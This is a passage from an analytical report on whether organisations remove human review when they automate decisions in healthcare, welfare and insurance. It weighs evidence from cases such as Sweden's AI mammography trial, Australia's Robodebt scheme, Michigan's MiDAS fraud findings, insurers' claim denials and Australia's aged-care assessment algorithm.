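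The AI software cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. Kristina Lång's team reported in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with a similar rate of false alarms. The higher detection rate could partly reflect harmless cancers, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. In 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI, so fewer readings had not led to more missed cancers.

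A radiologist still read every mammogram and could overrule the software, so the trial did not test AI alone. Its results support removing the second reader for lower-risk mammograms when this software is used in a screening programme like Sweden's.

The comparison with TB partly supports the claim that AI gets the least human review where it is least tested. Sweden kept at least one human reader throughout a trial of over 105,000 women, while WHO relied on evidence it rated as low certainty when it accepted that countries with far fewer radiologists could use software alone. But the difference may be justified, because many TB programmes, unlike Swedish clinics, have no radiologist to give up. TB software had also performed about as well as human readers, and a sputum test follows a positive result.

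MASAI is also evidence against the claim that cost pressure always removes human review where AI is least tested. Sweden is short of radiologists too, but its health service reduced their work where it had good data, and it measured the results. A staff shortage can lead to careful testing if the organisation has the money and patients for a large trial. Kenya's trial shows that such testing is possible in a poorer country, though it tested AI as an addition to existing staff, not a replacement for them.

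### Whether unreviewed AI would prolong the shortage

People who argue that AI is better than no care treat the shortage of doctors as fixed. Critics reply that a health ministry will have less reason to pay for doctors if it can point to a working chatbot in every village. The shortage would then continue, and the case for unreviewed AI would seem just as strong the next year.

The benefit of a doctor is better established than the benefit of AI alone. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Edward Okeke (2023), in which adding one doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved the quality of care and patients' health. No trial has shown a comparable effect for a language model that works without a clinician.

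Supporters can answer that the shortage is much older than the technology. J-PAL projects a worldwide shortfall of up to 11 million health workers by 2030. Training a doctor takes years, and a post that a ministry may fill in 2035 does not help a patient who is ill today. At 4 cents a patient, a tool like Penda's would cost about $40 for 1,000 visits, so buying it would not use up the money for a doctor's salary.

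But the low price also makes the salary look like an easy saving. In *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, Brey, Gitau, Miles and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the Gates Foundation, call AI "a reliable force multiplier, not a replacement". They warn that "without a workforce strategy, there is no safety strategy", but they also expect AI to let patients get more of their care from frontline workers, or look after themselves, at a lower cost per visit. This could free doctors for harder cases or give a ministry a reason to employ fewer of them.

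None of these studies measured how staffing changed after a clinic adopted AI, so the claim that AI prolongs the shortage is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by comparing districts that introduced AI at different times and counting the clinical posts each funded and filled over the following years.

Comparing AI with no care is least justified when whoever deploys the AI also removed the care. If a ministry cuts a clinic's only nurse and installs a chatbot, the chatbot may well be better than no care, but the ministry's decision should be judged against the care the nurse provided. Brey and colleagues note that falling aid budgets are already hitting health systems, so some clinics that now have no clinician may have had one recently. In those clinics, the fair test of unreviewed AI is whether patients do as well as they did before the clinic lost its clinician.

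## Inquiries and court records on welfare payments and health insurance

Welfare agencies and health insurers have usually automated decisions that officials or doctors used to make, whereas a village clinic that has never had a doctor can say that its AI replaces nobody. Inquiries and lawsuits have made some of the agencies' and insurers' files public, so outsiders can ask of each case whether a document shows that savings were the motive, which human step the organisation removed, what it had tested, and what errors people later found.

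Most of these cases involve rule-based systems, so they are better evidence of why organisations remove staff than of how learned models fail.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from the scheme, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

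Before Robodebt, officers examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where tax records and declared income differed most. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked employers what they had paid and when. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. Its designers wanted the process to run online with as little staff involvement as possible, which the commission called "critical to achieving the predicted savings". They left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. Human review disappeared mainly because the agency took on far more cases than its reviewers could handle.

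The software's main error was averaging income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total. If the person didn't supply better figures, the software divided the total evenly across the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits and correctly reports no income. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. Her yearly income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

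| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Pay after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit the software thinks she was due | (no claim) | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The software calculates a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850. With the 10 per cent penalty the scheme could add, the bill comes to $6,435, although she owes nothing. A payslip would have revealed the mistake, and the officers used to get pay details from employers as part of their job.

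Averaging works for someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight, and for the casual worker if her employer reports the exact dates of her job. Officials had previously used it in limited circumstances, often after the person agreed that it matched their real income. Robodebt applied it to anyone who didn't provide acceptable figures, including people with irregular pay, for whom it was least suitable.

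The agency ran pilots in 2015 but didn't properly evaluate them before the full launch in September 2016. Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots had contacted the agency, so officials could have predicted that the software would average the incomes of most of the others. Nobody had tested the screens on which people were supposed to correct their records. The agency went from running a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week.

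By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. Some of them may have owed money, so this isn't an error rate. But the method was unlawful, and in 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had to repay what it had collected and later agreed to pay compensation as well, so it bore much of the cost of its errors, but years after it had booked the savings.

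Outside scrutiny failed at first. The national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the ombudsman's investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the agency that ran the scheme, had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet. It found that the other four people investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

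Robodebt provides fuller evidence on all four questions than any other case here. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies proposing such savings document their assumptions and give them to the finance department to test.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

A later Australian case shows that human judgement can disappear without a savings target. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other requirements can lose their benefits. Until April 2022, officials had to impose the penalty if they found that a person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials a choice, so they also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but came in that afternoon might deserve leniency.

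The software continued to cancel a payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled this way between April 2022 and July 2024. The software cancelled another 45 people's payments after the department had decided to pause automated cancellations.

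An official looked at each of the 964 cases but didn't make the final decision that the law now required. All of them would have counted as reviewed in a survey of whether a human was involved.

The ombudsman blamed poor consultation, weak quality checks and delay. The department's policy team thought its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood the new law. Neither the department's quality checks nor the paying agency's caught the error. None of the ombudsman's findings concerns a savings target, so the case doesn't support the claim about cost.

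It also isn't known how many of the 964 had the wrong outcome, since an official who had considered the person's circumstances might still have cancelled some of the payments. But there were also problems with the software itself. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte found that it had become increasingly unstable and that its logic didn't match the law, and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound. The ombudsman published a second report that December, and the employment department accepted the recommendations that applied to it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

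### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan offers a rare comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement. In 2013, the cash-strapped state automated its search for unemployment fraud with software called MiDAS. The software sent questionnaires to people's online accounts, which many no longer checked, and could find them guilty of fraud if they didn't reply within ten days. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. This growth shows that the unemployment agency benefited, but not that it planned the errors.

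The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its old cases. In 2017 it reported that 85 per cent of 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of 22,589 findings with some human involvement. A smaller, earlier review had put the error rate for automated findings at 93 per cent, a figure people still often quote.

If both groups had started with the same mix of cases, human reviewers would have made a large difference. Of every 100 people the software suspected, 85 would have been innocent and 15 guilty. If reviewers kept all 15 guilty people, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 innocent ones to reduce the innocent to 44 per cent of those finally accused. They would then have caught 86 per cent of the wrongful suspicions, a higher rate than in most of the experiments on planted errors.

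But the two groups probably differed. The software could decide a case alone when someone hadn't replied, while officials were more likely to see cases in which the person had offered an explanation. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a thorough investigation to a quick approval. The comparison suggests that people prevented many false accusations, but the true catch rate could be well below 86 per cent. Even with people involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong, so bringing staff back would not alone have fixed the system.

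### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to working-age adults with almost no income. Software checks applicants against government databases and queries banks about how much money has entered the applicants' accounts. Anyone who has received more than R624 in a month can be refused. A High Court judge in Pretoria held in January 2025 that both checks and the online-only application process were unconstitutional (Twala, 2025).

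The bank check doesn't identify why money was sent. If a woman's brother sends her R700 to pay for a relative's funeral, the software treats it as her income. Applicants for the country's other means-tested grants can get help from staff in person, but applicants for this one had to use the website. Appeals were also online, and applicants couldn't submit new evidence, such as the funeral bill. The state conceded in court that this appeal process was too narrow.

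Twala found that the government persisted with the bank check to reduce the number of recipients and therefore the cost. The National Treasury denied this and said the check was meant to prevent fraud and mistaken payments. It also argued that ignoring gifts and other irregular payments could raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year. Twala treated this argument as evidence that the aim was to save money. His finding carries more weight than a critic's accusation, but he partly inferred it from the government's arguments.

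The government knew about the errors. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because officials didn't update them regularly, and the agency's own reports called the bank check a "blunt instrument". In a 2021 report, university researchers and a Treasury team suggested that the system was wrongly rejecting 35 per cent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. They inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, and did not recheck individual cases. The estimate predates the rules of April 2022, under which the bank check overrode the databases, so it doesn't measure the error rate of the system Twala judged.

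Between March and April 2022, as the new rules took effect, the number of people approved for the grant fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million because fewer people applied. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, perhaps because of the online form or because the government had cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in approvals to the updated digital process. But the approval rate was 69 per cent in both months, so this widely used figure doesn't show that the software had begun refusing a larger share of applicants. By March 2023, after the limit had risen to R624, the approval rate had fallen to 59 per cent, and the Treasury cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion.

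The government appealed, which suspended Twala's order (Daily Maverick, 2026). Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people receive the grant.

In *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the groups that brought the case, accuses the Treasury of attaching conditions to the social security agency's budget to make it use similar checks for children's, disability and old-age grants. So far this is a litigant's claim, but if the budget documents confirm it, they would directly link cost pressure to the spread of checks that a court had already found unfair to applicants for another grant.

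### New Zealand's booked savings

New Zealand estimated the savings before most of the changes began. The Ministry of Social Development's *Updating Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Use in MSD Processes*, a paper for the 2025 budget, includes expected net operating savings of NZ$157.9 million up to mid-2029 and a request for NZ$8.3 million of capital spending. The software will apply fixed rules to trigger reviews, request information and, in some cases, stop a benefit. It won't use generative AI or make decisions that require discretion.

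The paper doesn't explain where the savings come from. The ministry could be saving money by employing fewer staff, by finding more people who no longer qualify, or by stopping payments to people who qualify but miss a request for information. Only the last would be wrongful denial, and the total doesn't show how much of the savings comes from each.

The same plan puts people back into some decisions, including applications for food and dental grants. This may reflect a judgement that staff assess hardship better than software, as the informed-deployer theory would predict. But human review may also save money if staff refuse applications that software would have approved, so an agency that adds it isn't always spending more to protect claimants. For the automated decisions, the ministry's standard requires accuracy and human oversight, and a person must review any decision that a client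 challenges.

In 2026 the ministry wrongly suspended some people's benefits, and thousands of pensioners missed a winter energy payment. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association, a union representing public servants, blames both problems on job cuts and rushed law changes. It says the change behind the suspensions was "processed by real people". The union also warns that automation will lead to more mistakes, but its account is evidence of what can happen when an agency has too few staff, not of automated decisions causing errors.

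### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The main case involving a model trained on data from past patients comes from health insurance. The model, nH Predict, estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home, by comparing them with about six million patients in a database. UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, used it for members of Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount to cover older people. The insurer keeps much of what it doesn't spend on care.

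In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his nursing home after 19 days, and his family paid until he died about a year later. The families allege that the company let the model override doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care, and that doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

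Internal documents reported by the health news site STAT in 2023 suggest how both accounts could be partly true. Managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the length the model predicted, and later within 1 per cent. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Staff held to such a target may have little freedom to override the model, even if they are formally allowed to.

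A US Senate subcommittee investigation found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The company changed other parts of its review process over the same period, so the rise can't all be attributed to the nH Predict model. Outsiders have had little chance to test the model because the company treats it as proprietary. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims in a lawsuit against the company but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed, partly because the policy documents had told members that clinical staff would make the decisions. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

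### Cigna's bulk denials

Doctors at the insurer Cigna could override its claims software but had almost no time to do so. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described software that checks each test or treatment against a list of those approved for the patient's diagnosis. If the list doesn't include it, the software passes the claim to a doctor, who can reject it in a batch with many others. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

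At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. According to the documents, Cigna estimated that adding one type of nerve test to the system would save $2.4 million a year, and expected only about 5 per cent of people to appeal.

Cigna replied that the system is simple matching software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine procedures. It also said the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't keep anyone from getting care. The patient may still receive the bill, however. A refusal reached in 1.2 seconds can be correct if the list and the doctor's code are both accurate. ProPublica's figures show that review was a formality, but not how many of the refusals were wrong.

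### How Medicare's WISeR contractors are paid

Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot pays contractors partly according to how much they save Medicare. It began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. The contractors are technology companies that use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for selected treatments, such as some nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed after treatment.

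Medicare pays the contractors a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for measures of quality. If the share is 15 per cent, a contractor earns $1,500 by refusing a $10,000 implant. This is the negative *s* from the theory of review costs, unless the contractor loses the money through an appeal or a quality penalty.

WISeR requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to recommend refusal. But at Cigna, doctors also made the final decision. The rule's value depends on how long the clinicians spend on each case, how often they overrule the software, and whether their employer loses money when they do. Medicare could test the rule by having independent doctors recheck a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appeals.

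### What a high reversal rate can show

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth say that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate because more than 90 per cent of the refusals that patients appeal are reversed. But they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. That would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals for every 100,000 refusals. Any number of the other 99,800 could be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to almost 100 per cent.

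If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal and *r* is the share of appeals they win, the overall error rate lies between

*a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

The health-policy organisation KFF found that in 2023 people appealed 11.7 per cent of Medicare Advantage's refusals to approve care in advance, and won at least partly in 81.7 per cent of those appeals. If every appeal reached the right answer, the share of all refusals that were at least partly wrong could be anywhere from 9.6 per cent, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 97.9 per cent, if every one was wrong. The true share is probably well below 81.7 per cent, because people with strong cases and helpful doctors are more likely to appeal.

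A random sample gives a much better estimate of wrongful denials than appeals do. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on a sample of such refusals from one week in 2019. Reviewers found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules for coverage. That is a serious rate, but far lower than the appeals alone would suggest.

A reversal can also come from new evidence, in which case the original decision may have been reasonable. In South Africa, by contrast, the appeal panel can't consider new evidence and will confirm many wrong refusals, so a low reversal rate there would be weak evidence that the software is accurate.

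### The case for automated decisions

The strongest argument for the South African system is its scale. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, told the court that some 15 million people were on the system and that replacing the automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". If an official spent five minutes a month on each person, the agency would need about 7,800 full-time reviewers.

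But other forms of review would cost less. In March 2023 the agency turned down about 5.7 million applications. Spending five minutes reading each one would take about 3,000 people, but reading a random 1 per cent would take only 30. Even that sample would be enough to estimate the error rate, which the two sides had to argue about in court. The claimants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, also stressed that his clients wanted an in-person option only for the minority of new applicants who couldn't apply online.

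Speed matters to claimants too. The grant is awarded month by month, and a hungry person may prefer a quick decision that is sometimes wrong to a careful one that arrives too late. This supports automatic approval more than automatic refusal. An agency could immediately pay everyone the software approves and have staff check only the refusals.

Software also treats identical cases identically, whereas two officials might disagree about the same bank deposit. Michigan's 44 per cent error rate shows that human decisions can be very poor. Consistency is valuable when the rule fits the people it covers, but when it doesn't, as with Robodebt's casual workers, the software repeats the same mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it.

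Fraud and waste also cost money. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, which is hard to explain by medical need. Twala agreed that a large grant scheme needs safeguards against abuse, and the Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, argued that some mistakes are unavoidable in a system for millions of people. To judge whether the compromise is reasonable, a court would need to know how much fraud the checks prevent and how many eligible people they exclude. Twala's judgment cites no estimate of the fraud prevented, and the only estimate of exclusion is the one from 2021.

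### The bias in records of failure

Governments hold inquiries when something has gone wrong, so these cases can't show how often cost pressure leads agencies to remove human review, or how often removing it does harm. Suppose 1,000 agencies automate a decision, 900 of them to save money, and 20 later face an inquiry. Even if the motive made no difference to the outcome, about 18 of those 20 agencies would have automated to save money. Finding that motive in almost every scandal is therefore weak evidence that it causes scandals.

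What investigators find also depends on how deeply they look. Those in Operation Myrtleford had thousands of documents and heard more than 40 witnesses. Few other cases have had such scrutiny, so the lack of a document about savings in those cases doesn't prove that savings played no part.

Records of failure can also understate the problem. Inquiries happen only when victims know that something is wrong and have lawyers, journalists or an ombudsman to take up their complaints. Agencies that automate decisions about people who lack such help may make just as many errors and never face an inquiry. Most of the cases here come from Australia and the United States, but the claim is partly about countries with far fewer means of investigation.

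The records rarely compare an agency's poorly tested decisions with its well-tested ones. The South African records come closest, because an agency there denied applicants for one grant the human contact it gave applicants for its other grants. But the grants also differed in size, age and legal history, so testing may not explain why applicants were treated differently.

New Zealand could provide better evidence because its ministry recorded the expected savings before the outcome was known. The ministry is introducing the changes in stages between March 2026 and September 2027, automating some decisions and returning others to staff. If it rechecked a random sample of each kind of decision before and after the change, it would learn how many errors staff had been catching, even if no scandal followed.

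## Case study: the aged-care assessment tool in Australia

Australia pays trained assessors to interview older people who need help at home. Since 1 November 2025, the assessors have not been allowed to change the level of ongoing home support that software calculates from the answers. Robodebt removed most of the staff work on each case, but here the government kept the staff and ended their power to override the software, so a saving on wages can't explain the decision.

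### How answers become a funding level

The software is called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters answers about health, mobility and daily life. This can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The tool contains 11 standard clinical tests, which the assessor uses as needed. An algorithm then places the applicant in one of eight levels of the Support at Home program, refers them to a separate home-support program or classes them as ineligible. Another algorithm rates how urgent the case is.

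The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom-of-information law, describes three layers in the algorithm that sets the level. The first covers what the person can do, the second covers how well their needs are already met, and the third covers "compounding factors" that make their needs more complex than those of others with similar abilities and help. Suppose two men can't cook or shower alone. The first layer treats them alike, but the second separates them if one has a wife who helps him every day. If the other man also has dementia, the third layer may raise his level.

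Assessors can add notes in their own words, but the algorithm doesn't use them. The notes only help with planning services once the software has set the level.

The department told The Medical Republic that it knew of no AI in aged-care assessments (*DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*). The IAT applies fixed rules, most of which are published in the regulations. But the regulations don't include the regression equations in its third layer, which use past cases to estimate how much each factor matters. The IAT is therefore a rule-based system with some rules drawn from data, and those rules may fit badly when an applicant differs from the people in the data.

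### From the trials to the launch

A royal commission on aged care recommended a single assessment process in 2021. The following year, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people and could override its results. A three-month trial with real applicants began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. HelloCare (2025) reported that, under the official guide, assessors could still accept or adjust the tool's results in May 2025.

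The department changed the override rules just before the launch. Under the new manual, assessors could override the tool only to recommend residential care or short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They couldn't move a person from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. Providers and assessors said they had only a few days' notice.

A second official, the assessment delegate, formally makes each decision. Julia Atkinson, who runs home-support operations at the department, told senators that the delegate checks whether the assessor has used the tool properly. The delegate can't change the level either. So an official looks at every case, but applicants who disagree with the level have to request a review within 28 days.

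### What the budget decided

Rintoul, in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, reports that the government ruled out overrides as part of the 2024–25 federal budget process. The Medical Republic's summary of the Senate hearing also dates the decision to the lead-up to that budget.

The testimony quoted in The Medical Republic links the budget to the decision to use an algorithm, but not to the removal of the override. Greg Pugh, the senior official responsible for home support, said that the decision to use an algorithm went through the normal budget process. When senators asked who had removed the override, he said only that the decision was "made by government".

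The dates add to the doubt. The government presented that budget in May 2024, but its guide still allowed adjustments a year later, and officials were still working out instructions on overrides in October 2025. Either the department took more than a year to pass on a budget decision, or the government removed the override later.

The department told assessment organisations that the reason was legal. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set criteria for each level, and the department reads them as not allowing an assessor to choose another. This explains why assessors had to accept the result, but not why the government wrote the rules without an exception.

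None of these accounts estimates what removing the override would save. The Department of Finance's *Aged Care* (2025), a briefing for Senate hearings, puts the cost of delaying the whole reform package by four months at A$0.9 billion. This suggests the government expected the package to help its budget, but the package also included changes such as new co-payments, so the figure is weak evidence of what removing the override would save.

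In July 2026, the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, said that a bill to restore the override would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. If the figure is roughly right, reviewers' time can't account for most of it. The government's five-year contracts for all aged-care assessments are worth A$1.5 billion, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a summary by the national auditor (ANAO). Paying for every assessment a second time would add about a quarter of the minister's lower figure. Most of the rest would have to be extra care for people whose levels assessors had raised.

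Rae also said that only a "small number of people" have needs that the tool fails to capture. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he expected assessors to raise many levels that were already right.

In the *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent watchdog, accepts that the government introduced the IAT to make assessments consistent, but also thinks many of the program's features ration care and limit spending. That judgement is about the features' effects and doesn't show why the government removed the override.

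### The case against discretion

Pugh told the senators that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25 per cent of the home-care packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 per cent. Applicants in those places may have been older or sicker, but a difference this large suggests that assessors also applied different standards. The biased overrides in the European hiring experiment are another reason for caution.

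Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when they can't find a local provider.

The department could have kept assessments consistent without banning overrides, by letting assessors change home-support levels and looking into regions where they did so unusually often. The IAT still has an override function, which prompts the assessor for a reason, and the department planned to monitor how organisations used it.

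The minister also credits the reforms with faster assessments. In HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026), he says people waited up to ten months under the old system and wait less than a month under the new one. Ten months was a worst case, however, and the auditor's summary puts the average wait in October 2025, just before the launch, at 53.5 days.

Waits for funding have also fallen. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* reports that standard-priority applicants were waiting seven to eight months at the end of June 2026, down from as much as 11. The number of places the government funded may explain the fall as much as the tool does, and shorter waits don't show that people received the right level of funding.

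### Gaps in the testing

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the 2023 live trial for the department. It considered whether the data were fit for building a system that would work alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25, rather than set funding directly. Taylor Fry said it would be prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect funding, much like a shadow trial. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

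Taylor Fry understood that the department would first do substantial testing and use the results to decide how much responsibility a person should keep. It urged the department to validate the data further and not to rely on Taylor Fry's opinion alone. In October 2025, the department prepared an answer for assessors who might ask how it knew the algorithm would be right without their clinical judgement. The answer was that the algorithm was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments", which came from that trial.

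The trial was large, but assessors rarely used some of the clinical tests. In the first half, they made very little use of the tests of memory and thinking, including the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, which was designed for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The department noticed and reminded assessors partway through, so the full data may be better. Assessors used two incontinence scales and a depression scale with fewer than 3 per cent of people each, or under 660. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for those tests, but it still leaves fewer cases for estimating how such problems affect a person's need for care.

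The department made no exception for groups that the trial may have covered poorly. In its prepared answers, it said assessors couldn't override the algorithm for First Nations people but should consider "culturally appropriate validated tools". Assessors had rarely used one such tool in the first half of the trial.

Rare conditions are hard to cover even with 22,000 assessments. A disease that affects one applicant in 1,000 would appear only about 22 times. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that in June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent their cases were.

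Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that no studies have examined how well the assessments predict which services people go on to use or what happens to them. A less serious criticism in the article is that the errors of the 11 clinical tests compound when the tool combines them. If each test were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent of people. That figure overstates the problem, since few people need all 11 tests and one wrong score may not change the level.

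The department also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. These must have given it a much broader picture of applicants, but they can't show that the algorithm chooses the right level unless someone independently worked out what the right level was. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, the department's secretary, Blair Comley, couldn't confirm that independent clinicians had validated the final version. He said it was hard to say whether that version was "97 per cent the same" as the one tested, but there was a clear line from the trials to the final algorithm.

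### Phone assessments and requests for review

Pugh told the earlier hearing that about 24 per cent of IAT assessments took place by phone. An assessor on the phone can't see an unsafe staircase or an empty fridge, so she is less likely to notice when a person's answers give the wrong impression.

Correct answers can also lead to the wrong classification. Senator David Pocock described an older man with very poor sight who could get to the toilet because he knew his house well. The algorithm classified him as mobile and continent and put him at level two, although he couldn't see which medicines he was taking. Pocock argued that any experienced clinician would have chosen level four. The man's daughter moved in with him and used up her long-service leave while he waited for a reassessment. This is one senator's account of one case, but an assessor with the power to override the algorithm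 could have corrected this kind of error on the spot.

Requests for review rose after the launch. Liao reports 989 since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. If they all arrived by early June, that is about 141 a month, up from 14. Publicity may explain some of the increase, and some may be because assessors can no longer settle disagreements themselves.

| | Hearing in the first half of 2026 | Early June 2026 |
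|---|---|---|
| Requests since 1 November 2025 | about 800 | 989 |
| Reviews finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decisions changed | 24 | 132 |
| Changed, as a share of those finalised | 13% | 22% |

The June figure of 22 per cent is a share of all finalised requests, including 215 that people withdrew and 102 that had no legal standing. The department upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, so it changed 59 per cent of those 224. Liao's categories don't account for another 65 finalised requests, which could raise or lower the 59 per cent.

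As with the insurance appeals, these percentages can't show the tool's error rate, because so few people asked for a review. The share who asked was under 1 per cent if the department kept to its 2024–25 pace of at least 200,000 assessments a year. The figures also don't separate mistakes in the algorithm from wrong answers that an assessor entered.

### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the new review route

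On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the findings include a failure to comply with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, one on explaining automated decisions and one on auditing them. The Ombudsman also noted that the trials had used earlier versions of the tool, under earlier legislation.

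The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be fair, because people who have an algorithm's equations can understand it even if nobody else can. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was still unclear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce a result.

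The investigation's strongest finding is that assessors can't change a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision, and the department noted the recommendation without adopting it. The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or how often people got the wrong level.

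The Senate had already passed a bill on 2 July 2026 to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party opposed. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. It still needed to pass the House of Representatives. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, assessors could use the override when the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. An override that works only in that direction can correct wrongful denials but not levels that are too high, so every use would add to spending.

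A Senate committee's interim report in November 2026 also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee found flawed scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and residential homes too early. The article adds that an override wouldn't fix the scoring itself.

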